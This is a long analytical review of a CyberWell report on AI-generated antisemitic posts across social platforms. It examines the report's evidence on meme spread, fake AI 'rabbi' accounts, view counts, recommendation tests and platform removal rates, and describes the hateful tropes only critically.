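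CyberWell divides the meme's recent history into three phases and illustrates each with one post. The first post is a Facebook comment from January 2025. Someone had mocked Israel with a picture of its flag on toilet paper, and the commenter joked that Jews would claim even the toilet paper in other people's homes.

The second phase began in July 2025, when users started making videos with Veo 3, a version of Google's video generator that also produces speech. In CyberWell's example from TikTok, a visibly Jewish man walks up to someone in a market and announces that a watch was promised to his people. The scene then repeats with other objects, ending with New York City. *"Promised 3,000 Years Ago" Antisemitic AI-Generated Meme Takes Flight Online* (2025) reports that CyberWell had found more than 100 such videos by mid-August. In one, shared by an Instagram user with 1.5 million followers,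 the character says he was promised six million followers, an allusion to the Holocaust. Some platforms declined to treat the videos as bullying or harassment because the characters were fictional.

In the third phase the phrase returned to text. After the Bondi Beach shooting in December 2025, an X user applied it to a rabbi killed in the attack, to mock him and justify his death. The January comment had replied to a post about Israel, but the rabbi lived in Australia and was attending a Hanukkah celebration. Whatever one thinks of the phrase as a comment on a territorial claim, this user directed it at a man for being Jewish.

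In the second phase, users turned a sarcastic sentence into AI clips with a character, a voice and a short plot that anyone could repeat with a new object. The Jewish Chronicle (2025) described clips in which the men claim sandwiches, garden chairs and celestial bodies. Once a user has a prompt that works, changing the object takes a few seconds.

But AI did not create the meme, and probably did not first make it popular. Blue Square Alliance Against Hate, an American group that monitors antisemitism online, dates the phrase's antisemitic use to July 2014 in *What the Phrase “It Was Promised to Them 3,000 Years Ago” Means*. The group counted nearly 300,000 posts on X using it after 7 October 2023. Use of the phrase rose by 471% in the first seven months of 2025 compared with the same months of 2024, and 91% of the posts from 2025 appeared after March. CyberWell dates the AI videos to July,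 so much of this growth probably came before they could have had much effect. Blue Square does not publish monthly figures, however, so some of the increase could still have come from the videos.

The three phases also don't show that the videos led to the comment about the rabbi. People were already using the phrase to mock Jews in comments before anyone turned it into a video, and the X user may have picked it up from those comments. CyberWell chose one post for each phase, and three examples in chronological order cannot establish a cause. Better evidence would be a count of hostile comments before and after July 2025, or data on whether the commenters had seen the videos.

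The same problem affects what CyberWell calls the meme's next stage. By June 2026 people were filming themselves in gyms with a rope attachment from a weight machine over their heads, to imitate sidelocks, and declaring that the equipment had been promised to them. A man in New York also used the phrase to taunt a Jewish woman in the street. CyberWell presents this as AI-assisted satire moving into the physical world. The gym videos closely resemble the AI videos, including the music and the character who claims things, so the AI videos probably had some influence on them. The man in the street could have learned such a common phrase almost anywhere. The meme has also spread to subjects other than Jews, and The Forward found it on a video of a black bear wandering into a garage.

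### Are the posts aimed at children?

CyberWell writes that many of the posts use formats "designed to appeal to younger audiences". Press headlines were stronger. In Swindle's, the videos "target children", and Ynet titled its article *AI videos and memes turn antisemitism into viral content for kids*, although it wrote in the text only that much of the Holocaust material "appeared to" target children.

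CyberWell bases its inference on format and placement, and has no data on the ages of the people who watched or made the posts. The format argument is reasonable up to a point, since children like animated films and Minecraft, but so do many adults. The fake trailers work as parody only for viewers who know both the film style and what happened in the camps. A tag such as "#darkhumor" also suggests an audience that enjoys breaking taboos, which could mean teenagers or people in their thirties. Small children might watch such a trailer because it looks like a film they know, but that would not mean its maker intended it for them.

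The argument based on where the posts appeared is harder to assess. CyberWell reports that in many cases these posts appeared next to others that encouraged school shootings or sexualised minors, but it does not give a number or explain where they appeared together. If this was in a feed of recommended videos, the analysts' own viewing may have affected the result, because the software that recommends posts responds to what an account has watched before. Also, posts that sexualise minors are not necessarily intended for minors.

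In September 2025, ISD researchers tested what TikTok shows to teenagers by creating ten accounts for fictional British 15-year-olds. Eight had an assigned interest, such as left-wing politics, the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, or male lifestyle influencers, and two had none. The researchers trained each account by hand for an hour and a half, searching for suitable topics and watching relevant videos to the end. A bot then scrolled for 15 minutes a day over two weeks. In total, the accounts played more than 5,500 videos.

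The account interested in male lifestyle influencers received antisemitic conspiracy theories after about an hour. Later it received four videos that supported Hitler and either denied or celebrated the Holocaust. Accounts without political interests saw much less antisemitic material. Some of what the researchers found was AI-generated, including Hitler speeches in synthetic voices and image stickers in the comments. *Amplifying Antisemitism* does not give the share of recommended videos that were antisemitic or count the AI-generated ones separately. Each interest had one or two accounts, so the times are better read as examples than as averages.

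TikTok recommends antisemitic videos to accounts that give their age as 15, and some real teenagers have very likely seen posts like those in the dataset. That is a good reason for concern even if nobody set out to reach them. Blue Square Alliance Against Hate attributes 76% of the posts using the "3,000 years" meme since March 2025 to Gen Z or millennial accounts. This is only a rough guide to the audience's age, because those generations include people approaching 40 and the figure covers the people who posted the phrase rather than those who read it.

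### Fake rabbis

Impersonation is a different technique, and the main evidence for it comes from outside CyberWell's study. Combat Antisemitism Movement's *AI-Generated “Rabbi” Accounts on TikTok Disseminating Antisemitic Tropes* (2026) identifies 49 TikTok accounts with AI-generated rabbis who offer viewers insider "Jewish" financial advice. Together, the accounts had over 10 million likes and more than 950,000 followers, though people who followed several of the accounts are counted more than once. Swindle's *AI-Generated ‘Rabbis’ on TikTok Push Antisemitism, Generate Over 10 Million Likes* (2026) covered the investigation the week it came out, in early May.

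The rabbis in the posts appear to confess to things Jews are often accused of, such as controlling an industry or cheating the system. A viewer may suspect prejudice when an outsider makes these claims, but a rabbi who makes them about his own people seems to know what he is talking about. The Combat Antisemitism Movement argues that this gets past people's normal scepticism and gives them an excuse for repeating the claims, though it did not test the effect on viewers. JNS's *Many appear duped by AI ‘rabbi’ with 100,000 social-media followers* offers some support from another account, where some commenters thanked the "rabbi" for his wisdom even though the Hebrew inscriptions behind him were partly nonsense, while others noticed that something was wrong.

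The Combat Antisemitism Movement also calls the accounts a coordinated campaign, but the evidence for this claim is weaker. Its researchers closely examined 24 videos from four of the 49 accounts. They found the same themes, wording and storylines, and concluded that someone had probably organised the effort. They do not report shared payment details, identical files or synchronised uploads, which would be stronger evidence. Its announcement of the study, *Fake AI ‘Rabbis’ Spread Antisemitic Tropes in Coordinated TikTok Campaign*, nevertheless states the coordination as fact.

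Imitation for money could explain the similarities just as well, since anyone who saw an account succeed could copy its script without contacting its owner. An earlier AI-generated rabbi on Instagram had 1.4 million followers when Meta removed the account in March 2026, and Jewish Insider's *Meta removes antisemitic AI account ‘Rabbi Goldman’ after backlash* (2026) reports that several similar accounts soon appeared. His videos led viewers to a website selling a $9 guide to making money "like the Jews". The site claimed over 4,000 buyers, according to The Algemeiner's *AI-Generated Antisemitic Rabbi Racks Up Millions of Followers with Questionable Financial Advice*, which would mean about $36,000 in sales. People also use this business model with content that has nothing to do with Jews. EBU's *Yang Mun*, an investigation by European public broadcasters, describes an AI-generated wellness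 guru who reaches millions of people and sells them e-books.

Even if the motive is commercial, the videos are still harmful, because they promote the idea that Jews have secret knowledge about money and can spread it even to viewers who consider it a compliment. But a commercial motive would change what a platform should look for, since unconnected people will keep posting copies of the same sales pitch after the platform has removed one network.

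Coordinated impersonation does happen, and it predates the use of AI. Fagan (2021), in *Operation My Fellow Jews*, documents how, in August 2019, an anonymous 4chan user publicly called on others to pose as Jews on Twitter. They created dozens of accounts, many with the names of invented rabbis, and posted inflammatory messages until Twitter suspended them. People have since used AI tools to give such characters a face and a voice. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Instagram’s Algorithm Is Promoting Antisemitic Content, Report Finds* that when the Nexus Project searched for "synagogue" from a new Instagram account, the top result was a video of an AI-generated rabbi welcoming the Antichrist.

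A more recent account on X combines the fake rabbi with two of the other techniques. According to Lead Stories' *Fake New York Post Headlines From Parody Rabbi Account* (2026), the account's owner posts what look like screenshots of newspaper headlines and asks the chatbot Grok whether the stories are real. The profile describes the rabbi as a fictional character and the account as "parody & satire", but someone who sees only a copied screenshot will not see that notice.

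## Does the report show a rise, and how many people saw the posts?

CyberWell bases its case for a rise on the dates of the posts. Of the 307 posts, 302 (98.4%) date from June 2025 or later, which leaves five from the first five months of that year. In its report, CyberWell calls this a "sharp inflection point" in the volume and normalisation of AI-generated antisemitism. In the press release, CyberWell (2026) says such content "exploded".

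The difference between the early and later months is too large to be chance. If the posts had been spread evenly over the fourteen months, about 110 would have fallen in January to May 2025. CyberWell found an average of one a month in that period and about 34 a month afterwards (both by calculation). Its analysts had already been monitoring AI-generated material regularly since October 2023, and early in 2025 they noticed isolated cases such as AI-made songs blaming Jews for the assassination of John F. Kennedy.

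### Other explanations for the jump

The dataset is a convenience sample, made up of posts CyberWell was able to find rather than a random sample of all such posts. The number found each month therefore depends on how long and how well its analysts searched, as well as on how many posts existed. If they spent four times as long searching after June, and found posts three times as quickly because they knew what to look for, the monthly count would rise twelvefold even if nothing changed on the platforms. CyberWell does not report its search hours or monthly counts, so outsiders cannot correct for this.

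The song about Tel Aviv also makes it harder to tell whether there was a rise, since it accounts for "a significant share" of the posts. CyberWell identified the song in June 2025 and asked the platforms to remove it on a large scale. Once analysts know a song, they can search for every video that uses it, and each video counts as a separate post. Dozens of videos that use one song are weaker evidence of a general trend than dozens of unrelated videos.

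New generators also appeared around this time, with Google releasing Veo 3 in May 2025 and OpenAI releasing Sora 2 in September. They make a real increase more likely, because they let people make talking cartoon characters in minutes. But Sora's watermark also made AI videos easier to recognise, and CyberWell used watermarks as one of its signs of AI content.

The new tools also increased the amount of AI video on every subject. If all AI video grew tenfold and the antisemitic share stayed the same, antisemitic AI video would grow tenfold too. CyberWell would then be right that the volume had grown, but it would have no evidence of normalisation, which requires a larger share or greater acceptance among viewers.

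CyberWell's earlier *The Evolution of Online Antisemitism* measured growth more carefully. It compared the eleven months before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 with the eleven months after it. CyberWell's software flagged 135,556 posts as probably antisemitic in the first period and 185,229 in the second, an increase of 36.6%. The periods are equally long, and a software count depends much less on how many hours analysts work. Even so, Blue Square Alliance (2026) warns in its review of the year that changes over time can reflect public attention and how the platforms work, as well as changes in overt hate speech.

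The 98.4% figure shows that CyberWell found far more AI-generated antisemitism from June 2025 onwards. This and the arrival of the new tools make a real rise likely. The figure does not show how large the rise was or whether it continued after the summer, because the report gives a single total for all nine later months.

### Thirty million views

The posts drew 30,345,631 views, 2,664,979 likes, 146,126 shares and 43,658 comments. The likes, shares and comments add up to about 2.85 million engagements, and 93% of them were likes.

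The number of people who saw the posts is unknown, but it is probably well below 30 million. Many readers will take "reach to tens of millions", in the headline of CyberWell's press release, to mean people, but the total is a count of views. Someone who watches a looping video three times may add three views, and someone who comes across ten of the posts adds at least ten. The five platforms also count views by different rules, so adding them up mixes different units, and a view can mean little more than that a post appeared briefly on a screen.

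Estimates of how many people saw such posts can go much further than this. In March 2026 the Combat Antisemitism Movement reported on 100 antisemitic posts that Instagram had recommended to its researchers' accounts over 96 hours. The posts had 5.3 million likes and 3.8 million shares, from which the group estimated a "potential reach" of up to 280 million users, or about 53 users for every like. CyberWell's dataset has about 11 views for every like. At that ratio, 5.3 million likes would mean roughly 60 million views, from fewer people because some would view more than once. The true number of views could be higher, since the ratio varies and people shared the Instagram posts much more often. But "up to 280 million" is an upper limit, which readers could easily mistake for the number of people who saw the posts.

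CyberWell's view total leaves out some views. Facebook and Instagram supplied view counts only for videos, so pictures there add likes to the engagement total but nothing to the view total. By subtraction, Facebook accounts for about 12.7% of the dataset, or 39 posts, but CyberWell does not say how many of them were pictures. The total also excludes views of copies of the videos that CyberWell's analysts did not collect.

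CyberWell also calls this its most viewed dataset to date, which is hard to reconcile with its annual report for 2025. In that report, CyberWell writes that flagged posts on X alone had almost 30 million views. Posts on X made up 37% of that dataset, so for the AI dataset to have more views, the other 63% would need to have drawn well under a million views in total. CyberWell may not have recorded views for all of those posts. The comparison per post is more favourable to its argument, since the AI-generated posts averaged about 99,000 views each. Judging by its figures for Holocaust denial, the annual dataset contained more than 2,300 posts, so the posts on X probably averaged 35,000 views or fewer.

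### A few posts drew most of the views

The views were very unevenly distributed. The post counts and averages in this table are calculations from CyberWell's percentages.

| Group of posts | Number of posts | Share of views | Average views per post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 76 | 62.4% | 249,000 |
| The four other platforms | 231 | 37.6% | 49,000 |
| One Instagram account | 17 | 18.6% | 332,000 |
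| All other accounts | 290 | 81.4% | 85,000 |
| Violent posts | 102 | 33.7% | 100,000 |
| All other posts | 205 | 66.3% | 98,000 |

Instagram's posts averaged about five times as many views as posts on the other platforms, though missing view counts for Facebook pictures exaggerate the gap. Only part of Instagram's lead comes from the account that produced the fake news segments, because Instagram's other posts averaged about 225,000 views. That average assumes that all 17 of the account's posts were on Instagram.

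A few posts this popular can raise the average well above what a typical post gets. The account's fake breakfast show drew about 6% of all likes in the dataset. The TikTok film trailer that CyberWell features as an example had about 66,500 views, below the overall average. The median (the number of views that half the posts exceed) would give a better idea of a typical post, but CyberWell doesn't publish it.

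Even the median view count probably overstates how many views a typical AI-generated antisemitic post gets. Search results and feeds tend to put popular posts first, so CyberWell will have missed many videos with few views. The same bias could affect the comparison between platforms if CyberWell's analysts found Instagram posts mainly through a few large accounts.

### Did the most violent posts reach the most people?

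CyberWell's press release cites posts glorifying or calling for violence as evidence that the most extreme material "spread the fastest and reached the widest audiences", but its figures don't support this. These posts made up 33.2% of the dataset and drew 33.7% of the views, so on average they got about as many views as the other posts. CyberWell has not published any data on how quickly posts gained views to support the claim about speed.

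Violent posts drew more reactions. They received 41.4% of the engagement, which works out to about 11,600 likes, comments and shares per post, against 8,200 for the others. Nearly all the engagement was likes, and people rarely like a post in protest, so most of it was probably approval. CyberWell mostly keeps to this narrower and better supported point in the report itself.

Violent posts might still have reached more people under equal conditions. Platforms removed them more often than the others, which may have reduced their audiences. Facebook and Instagram together also hosted more of them than any other company's platforms, so missing view counts for pictures could leave out some of their audience. But CyberWell would need figures that account for these effects to make the claim.

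### Is violence twice as common in AI-generated posts?

CyberWell also reports that AI-generated antisemitic posts are more than twice as likely as "user-generated" ones to call for violence or justify it. It compares the 307 posts in its AI dataset with the dataset behind its annual report for 2025. Such posts make up 33.2% of the AI dataset, so they must make up less than 16.6% of the annual one.

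Both datasets are convenience samples, and they differ in more than the use of AI. X supplied 37% of the annual dataset but 8.1% of the AI dataset. If violent posts are more or less common on X than elsewhere, that alone would change the ratio. CyberWell could have avoided this problem by comparing posts from the same platform and months.

The song also affects the count of violent posts, because CyberWell treats it as celebrating and justifying violence. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 of the 102 violent posts used it. Without them, 52 of the remaining 257 posts would be violent, or about 20%, and the gap with the annual dataset could shrink to a few percentage points. The song belongs in the dataset, but we can't conclude from one creator's wartime hit that AI-generated antisemitism is generally more violent.

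The label "user-generated" is also confusing, since users made the AI posts too. The annual dataset probably includes some AI material, because the annual report discusses the fake film trailers. That overlap would make the difference look smaller than it is. CyberWell also writes in the annual report that much of the antisemitism people make with AI uses humour and hints, without open hate speech or praise for violence. That can be true even if a third of the posts are violent, but the press release would give readers a very different impression from the annual report.

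### Do the platforms recommend such posts?

CyberWell takes the high view counts as a sign of growing "algorithmic amplification", meaning that recommendation systems, which choose the posts users see, are showing the material to more people. View counts alone cannot establish this, because a viewer might have followed the account, received the video from a friend or searched for it. Researchers can learn more by opening new accounts and recording which posts the systems show them.

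The Nexus Project's *A Guide To Antisemitism On The New Instagram* (2026) describes a test of this kind, published in November. The researchers opened an account that followed only Instagram's official account, searched for "synagogue" and watched a few of the suggested videos. In less than an hour, antisemitic posts filled nearly the whole feed. Harrison Dupré adds that over half of these posts came from verified accounts, and that the AI-generated video at the top of the search results had more than a million views.

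The Nexus Project concludes that Instagram recommends antisemitism to people who never searched for it. The search results support this, because the search term, "synagogue", is neutral. The feed is weaker evidence, because the researchers had already watched a series of antisemitic videos, which affects what Instagram recommends. A second new account that searched for "church" or "mosque" would have shown whether Instagram treats Jewish subjects differently.

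A journalist then repeated the test while giving the software fewer signs of interest. In *I Created a Completely Fresh Instagram Account*, Harrison Dupré (2026) describes searching for four neutral terms, including "rabbi" and "Judaism", without liking a post or following anyone. The first results included both conspiracy theories and a travel video about beautiful synagogues. Within 20 minutes, antisemitic conspiracy theories appeared in the home feed. The journalist had opened some of the hateful posts and looked through the accounts that posted them, so the software still received some signs of interest.

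An earlier study, *Algorithmic Escalation* (Marks, 2026), also tried to remove those signs. In May 2026, the Combat Antisemitism Movement's research centre ran two new Instagram accounts, one following wellness influencers and the other fitness influencers. Over three 45-minute sessions, the researchers engaged only with ordinary posts about health and self-improvement. When a video expressed distrust of institutions, a conspiracy theory or antisemitism, they only recorded its link. They classified 32.2% of the wellness account's 59 recorded videos and 24% of the fitness account's 71 as coded or explicit antisemitism, which works out to 19 and 17 videos.

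The 32% and 24% figures are probably shares of the videos the researchers recorded, not of everything the accounts saw. The researchers recorded no videos in the fitness account's first session, though Instagram must have shown it some. They seem to have left out ordinary posts, which would make the antisemitic share of the full feed lower. Recording a link also takes a few seconds, and Instagram's software may treat a pause as interest. Still, 36 antisemitic videos in four and a half hours is a lot for accounts that had shown no interest in Jews.

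The same centre later compared popular clips with less popular ones in *Antisemitic content nearly seven times more likely to go viral* (Lempkowicz, 2026). It sampled 1,960 videos, each with more than 5,000 views, from five Instagram accounts that repost moments from livestreams. Only 4.7% of the videos (92) were antisemitic, but they made up 32% (24 of 75) of the top videos, counting the fifteen most viewed from each account. The "nearly seven times" in the title compares these two percentages. Antisemitic clips were nearly ten times as likely as the other clips to reach an account's top fifteen (about 26% against 2.7%).

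Unlike CyberWell's, this study counts the other posts. But it covers five accounts that specialise in provocative streamers, whose fans may seek out the most offensive moments even if Instagram doesn't promote them. It also doesn't separate AI-generated clips from real footage.

AI could make recommendation systems easier to exploit. The Nexus Project points out that when material is easy to produce, a creator can keep trying until something succeeds. Someone who needs a day to draw a cartoon can test one idea in that time, while someone with a video generator can upload twenty versions and rely on the recommendation system to promote the one people watch. This could plausibly explain why some accounts in CyberWell's dataset succeeded, though none of these tests measured it.

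Meta disputes the Nexus Project's findings. It told Harrison Dupré that the report contained factual inaccuracies and that the prevalence of hateful conduct on its platforms "has remained consistent" since 2025. Meta defines prevalence as the estimated share of all views that go to posts that break its rules. That is the right kind of measure, but it covers hatred of every group, so antisemitism could grow while the total stayed level. It also depends on Meta's rules, which were loosened in January 2025, so posts that became permissible then would no longer count, however many people saw them.

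Together, the tests make it very likely that Instagram recommends antisemitic videos, some of them AI-generated, to people who have shown little or no interest in them. The earlier test by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found much the same on TikTok. The tests don't show how often this happens to ordinary users, because each used only a few accounts and most began with a choice of topic that could affect the result.

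### What other monitors have counted

The Online Hate Prevention Institute (OHPI), an Australian organisation, has tracked antisemitism over a longer period and on more platforms than CyberWell's AI study covers. Its October 2026 report, *Analysing the new normal*, covers eleven platforms, from Facebook and TikTok to Gab and Telegram. The Yeshiva World's *ONLINE ANTISEMITISM* reports that OHPI recorded more antisemitic content in the latest three months than in any comparable period since it began in 2022. No platform had returned to its level before 7 October 2023, and levels on Instagram, TikTok and YouTube had risen above their first surge.

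Staff at the Online Hate Prevention Institute (OHPI) also search for posts by hand. *Antisemitism co-lab* gives a total of more than 13,400 items between October 2023 and November 2025, with at least 800 from each of ten platforms. The staff sorted every item into one of 27 categories based on the IHRA definition, reported it and kept a copy. This is still not a random sample, but repeated rounds on the same platforms can be compared over time if the staff search equally hard in each round.

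OHPI's earlier report found that antisemitism declined late in 2024 and rose again during 2025, so some of the increase in AI-generated posts that CyberWell reports may be part of a broader increase in antisemitism. OHPI also found that traditional conspiracy theories still dominate most platforms, which fits CyberWell's finding that AI users mostly recycle old stereotypes. But OHPI's published results don't separate AI-generated posts from the rest, so they can't confirm a rise in AI-generated antisemitism.

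In *Online-Antisemitismus*, a German study from the following month, Tiedemann (2026) and four colleagues at the research centre CeMAS examine mainly left-wing and migrant protest circles on Instagram, where posts about Israel stood out, and extreme-right networks on X, where conspiracy theories did. In both settings, people often used irony, humour and visual codes, which made the posts appealing to a wider public and harder to identify. This German evidence supports CyberWell's description of coded language. However, the study is not specifically about AI, and because the researchers chose the circles and networks in advance, the results are weak evidence of how common antisemitism is on either platform.

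*The Ethics of Generative AI in Anonymous Spaces* (Gaba and De Cristofaro, 2025) is the closest match to CyberWell's subject, but it covers AI-generated images from 4chan's politics board, a much more extreme place with very little moderation. Gaba and De Cristofaro collected about 900 images from April to July 2024. Over 800 came from a Twitter account that reposts material from the board, and just over 100 came from threads devoted to making AI propaganda. They kept only the images that an AI detector rated more than 85% likely to be artificial, which left 66 different images.

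Of these, 19 images (28.8%) were antisemitic. Another 28.8% contained racist elements and 9.1% Nazi imagery, with some overlap. Even a perfectly random sample of this size would have a wide margin of error, calculated here as about 19% to 41%. This sample was far from random, because whoever ran the Twitter account had already selected most of the images. The result roughly describes what some 4chan users made with AI and shouldn't be generalized to Instagram or TikTok.

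The study is more useful for dating the fake film trailers. One of the images, made at least eleven months before CyberWell's turning point, imitates a Disney-Pixar film poster to mock Jewish families. Later video generators made it possible to turn such a poster into a trailer.

### What a real estimate would need

A prevalence estimate starts with a count of all the posts, or all the views, in a defined place and period. Researchers have had this for 4chan for years. *A Quantitative Approach to Understanding Online Antisemitism* (2018) used 67.4 million posts and 5.9 million images from the site's politics board, gathered between July 2016 and January 2018. Researchers can draw a random sample from a collection like that and calculate what share is antisemitic.

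In *Online antisemitism across platforms* (2021), for example, software classified 8.5% of 10,000 random English posts from Gab, a network popular with the far right, as antisemitic, and 15% of 100,000 from the unmoderated forum 8chan. The software makes mistakes, but the percentages apply to a clearly defined group of posts, those written in English on those sites in 2020.

On a mainstream platform the share is much smaller, so it is harder to measure. If one view in 10,000 went to an AI-generated antisemitic post, a random sample of 307 views would most likely contain none. Researchers would need about a million views to find 100 cases. They could have software sort a very large random sample, then have people check some of the posts it flagged and some it passed to estimate how many it got wrong.

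They would also have to repeat the exercise every month with the same method, and report volume and share separately, because the two can move very differently. The Jerusalem Post describes a study of Spanish-language posts in which the antisemitic share of content on Facebook fell by just over three percentage points after the 2025 ceasefire in Gaza, while the daily volume of hateful content fell by nearly half. For AI-generated antisemitism, the most informative measures would be the share of AI-generated posts that are antisemitic and the share of antisemitic posts that are made with AI. A rise in only the second would suggest that people who already post such material are switching to AI.

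Only the platforms have complete records of views, so outsiders cannot do all of this without their help. CyberWell could still improve its figures with little extra work. It could search for the same number of hours each month with a fixed list of terms, publish the monthly counts with and without the Tel Aviv song, and give the median number of views alongside the total.

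## What do the platforms forbid, and how much did they remove?

TikTok, Meta, YouTube and X all ban hate speech, and each also has rules for AI-generated material. The hate speech rules determine whether a post about Jews can stay up, while most of the AI rules are meant to let viewers know that a picture or voice is artificial.

### The rules on hate speech

TikTok words its ban broadly. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, reproduces the summary in force from September 2025. The summary bans content that "promotes hate or attacks people" because of attributes such as race or religion. In an earlier version of its guidelines, TikTok (2024) explained that the ban covers "explicit or implicit content that attacks a protected group". Many of the 307 posts attack Jews only implicitly, so a ban on explicit attacks alone would not cover them.

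TikTok can leave up a post that demeans a group only indirectly, through a stereotype or an insinuation, but keep it out of the For You feed of recommended videos. In practice, such posts are hard to distinguish from implicit attacks, which TikTok removes. A moderator could put the video of the bank-robbing squirrel in either category.

According to CyberWell, Meta and TikTok both explicitly ban Holocaust denial and the classic stereotypes about Jews. In January 2025, Meta renamed its hate speech policy "Hateful Conduct" and dropped several restrictions, mainly on what users may say about immigration, gender and sexuality, but it kept its bans on Holocaust denial and on claims that Jews control banks, politics or the media. It also announced that it would focus its software on the most serious violations, such as terrorism and child abuse, and would usually wait for a user report before acting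 on lesser ones. For antisemitism, this new reliance on user reports probably mattered more than the changes in wording.

A platform can leave up a post that its rules clearly forbid, as happened in a case from June 2026. An AI-generated picture on Facebook showed a Jewish man laughing with the devil, with a caption accusing Jews of blackmailing politicians. Meta explains in *Reported AI-Generated Image of Jewish Man With the Devil* (2026) that it first left the post up. It reviewed the post again only after the Oversight Board brought up the case, and then removed it under its existing Hateful Conduct policy, without needing a new rule about AI.

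YouTube deals with antisemitism through broader provisions on harmful stereotypes and the denial of violent events. X takes a similar approach and also lists Holocaust denial as a violation in its policy on abuse and harassment. But CyberWell writes in its annual report for 2025 that, in practice, X permitted posts casting doubt on the scale and methods of the Holocaust as long as they did not explicitly target Jews. The platforms' written policies are therefore only a partial guide to what users will find there.

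### The rules on AI

TikTok requires users to label AI-generated or edited media that shows realistic people or scenes. Even when such media is labeled, TikTok bans fake authoritative sources, fake crisis events and some false depictions of public figures. If the fake breakfast show had appeared on TikTok instead of Instagram, this ban could have covered it. CyberWell considers TikTok's AI policy the most comprehensive of the four because it states that the ban on hate speech applies to a post "even if it's AI-generated". TikTok had already written in *Supporting responsible, transparent AI-generated content* that it never allows content that violates its guidelines, whether or not someone made it with AI.

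Meta and YouTube require users to disclose AI-generated content, under provisions separate from their main rules. Meta also says it removes posts that break its standards, whether or not AI made them. X bans "inauthentic media" that could cause widespread confusion on public issues, endanger public safety or do serious harm.

On 3 March 2026 X added a rule on AI-generated images of armed conflict. A user who posts one without disclosing that AI made it is suspended for 90 days from Creator Revenue Sharing, the programme through which X pays users for popular posts. A repeat offence brings permanent exclusion. The rule doesn't penalise users outside the programme, and a hateful AI image of war complies with it as long as the user discloses that AI made the image. The latest posts in the dataset date from February, so the rule could not have influenced the people who made them.

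TikTok has announced several changes since CyberWell published its report. In July it said it would test ways of detecting accounts that post AI-generated spam about politics, medicine or financial advice (Southern, 2026, *TikTok Targets AI-Generated Spam Accounts In High-Risk Topics*). The last category might cover some of the AI-generated rabbis who sell money tips, though TikTok would be acting against them for spam, not antisemitism. A notice reproduced in Too Long Didn't Read's *Community Guidelines* (2026) gives 24 September as the date for new guidelines, so CyberWell quotes the previous version. In November TikTok announced further measures on AI transparency and parental control (Hutchinson, 2026, *TikTok adds new AI transparency and parental controls*).

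### Labelled and still hateful

CyberWell's main criticism of these policies is that most of them require disclosure of AI use but do not address what people use it for. A user can follow a disclosure rule and still post an attack on Jews. In two of CyberWell's examples, TikTok labeled the squirrel video as AI-generated, and the Instagram post of a gunman killing a group of Jews had the hashtag "#ai" in its caption. Both scenes were obviously artificial, and disclosing that did not make them less hateful.

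The labelling rules don't cover some of the posts. TikTok requires labels only for realistic scenes and people, so a user doesn't have to label a cartoon about a concentration camp. Labels would help most with the smaller number of posts that depend on deception, such as the fabricated picture of the Bondi Beach survivor, where a prominent label would undermine the accusation.

The criticism is correct, but it doesn't establish that the rules have a gap. Platforms wrote disclosure rules to prevent deception. They address hatred in their hate speech policies, and nothing in those policies, as CyberWell describes them, exempts AI-generated posts. Saying so explicitly, as TikTok does, could help an unsure moderator, but it prohibits nothing new. If AI-generated posts stay up more often than similar posts made without AI, the likelier reasons are that software fails to recognise them or that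 moderators mistake them for harmless jokes. Removal figures are needed to show whether they do stay up more often.

The case for a gap is stronger in the rules on bullying. CyberWell points out that, except on TikTok, these rules may not cover mockery of victims when a post doesn't target an identifiable person. AI generators make it easy to invent victims. A post that mocks an invented child in a camp may therefore be allowed under harassment rules that may forbid mocking a real Holocaust survivor, even though both posts send the same message about Jews.

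### How many posts came down?

The post counts in this table are calculated here from the removal percentages CyberWell publishes. The 95% confidence intervals in the last column are also calculated here. They show roughly how far chance alone could move a rate if the posts were a random sample.

| Platform | Posts | Removed | Removal rate | Range due to chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 110 | 97 | 88.2% | 81–93% |
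| Meta | 115 | 77 | 67% | 58–75% |
| YouTube | 57 | 16 | 28.1% | 18–41% |
| X | 25 | 5 | 20% | 9–39% |
| All | 307 | 195 | 63.5% | 58–69% |

Chance cannot explain the gap between TikTok and Meta on one side and YouTube and X on the other. But the counts are too small to rank YouTube above X. If X had removed two more posts, its rate would have been 28%, almost the same as YouTube's.

The uncertainty is larger than the table shows, because the posts are a convenience sample and many are not independent of each other. A single Instagram account supplied 17 posts, about 15% of Meta's total if all were on Instagram. Suspending an account removes all its posts at once. If Meta had removed all 17, its removal rate for everyone else's posts would be 61%. If it had removed none of them, the rate would be 79%.

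The song about Tel Aviv raises the same problem on a larger scale. CyberWell asked the platforms to remove it wherever it appeared, and software can find copies of a recording far more easily than it can interpret a new joke. If, for example, 50 of the posts used the song and the platforms removed them all, the removal rate for the other 257 would be about 56%.

### Violent posts

Platforms removed 89 of the 102 posts (87.3%) that called for, glorified or justified violence against Jews, and 106 of the 205 other posts (about 51.7%). CyberWell doesn't publish the second rate, but that rate better reflects how platforms handle the stereotypes and Holocaust jokes that make up most of the dataset.

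Platforms seem to treat violent posts more strictly than other posts, although the song could account for part of the difference in removal rates. Where people posted the violent material doesn't seem to explain all of it. TikTok removed most posts of every kind, so any category with many TikTok posts would have a high removal rate, but CyberWell writes that Meta hosted more of the violent posts than any other company. Even if TikTok had hosted as many as Meta, and YouTube and X none, we would expect about 79 removals at the platforms' usual rates, and there were 89.

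The posts that stayed up were mostly implicit. On Meta's platforms and YouTube, they mainly showed Jews as greedy or made fun of the Holocaust. On TikTok, they relied on coded language or on caricature without slurs. Some of the 112 surviving posts may have broken no platform rule, and CyberWell doesn't say how many, so they shouldn't all be counted as failures of enforcement. If 84% of all the posts, including those removed, were violations, as in CyberWell's 2022 collection of tweets, about 258 would have broken the rules. The platforms would then have removed about 76% of those, assuming that every removed post was a violation. The 84% comes from another platform and an earlier set of rules, so this only illustrates how much the missing figure could matter.

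### Reported posts and unknown delays

The removal rates cover posts that someone had reported to the platforms, as CyberWell explains in its press release. The report presents these rates as a measure of how platforms moderate AI-generated antisemitism, so a reader who sees only the report could easily mistake 88.2% for the share of such posts that TikTok finds and removes on its own.

TikTok (2025) stated in an announcement of its updated guidelines that automation identifies and takes down over 85% of the content it removes for violations, and that the company removes 99% of that content before anyone reports it. These are shares of what TikTok removed, so they don't show how much it missed. Early removal also limits CyberWell's dataset, which can include only posts that were still up when its analysts searched, so it would leave out any antisemitic video that TikTok's software had already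 deleted.

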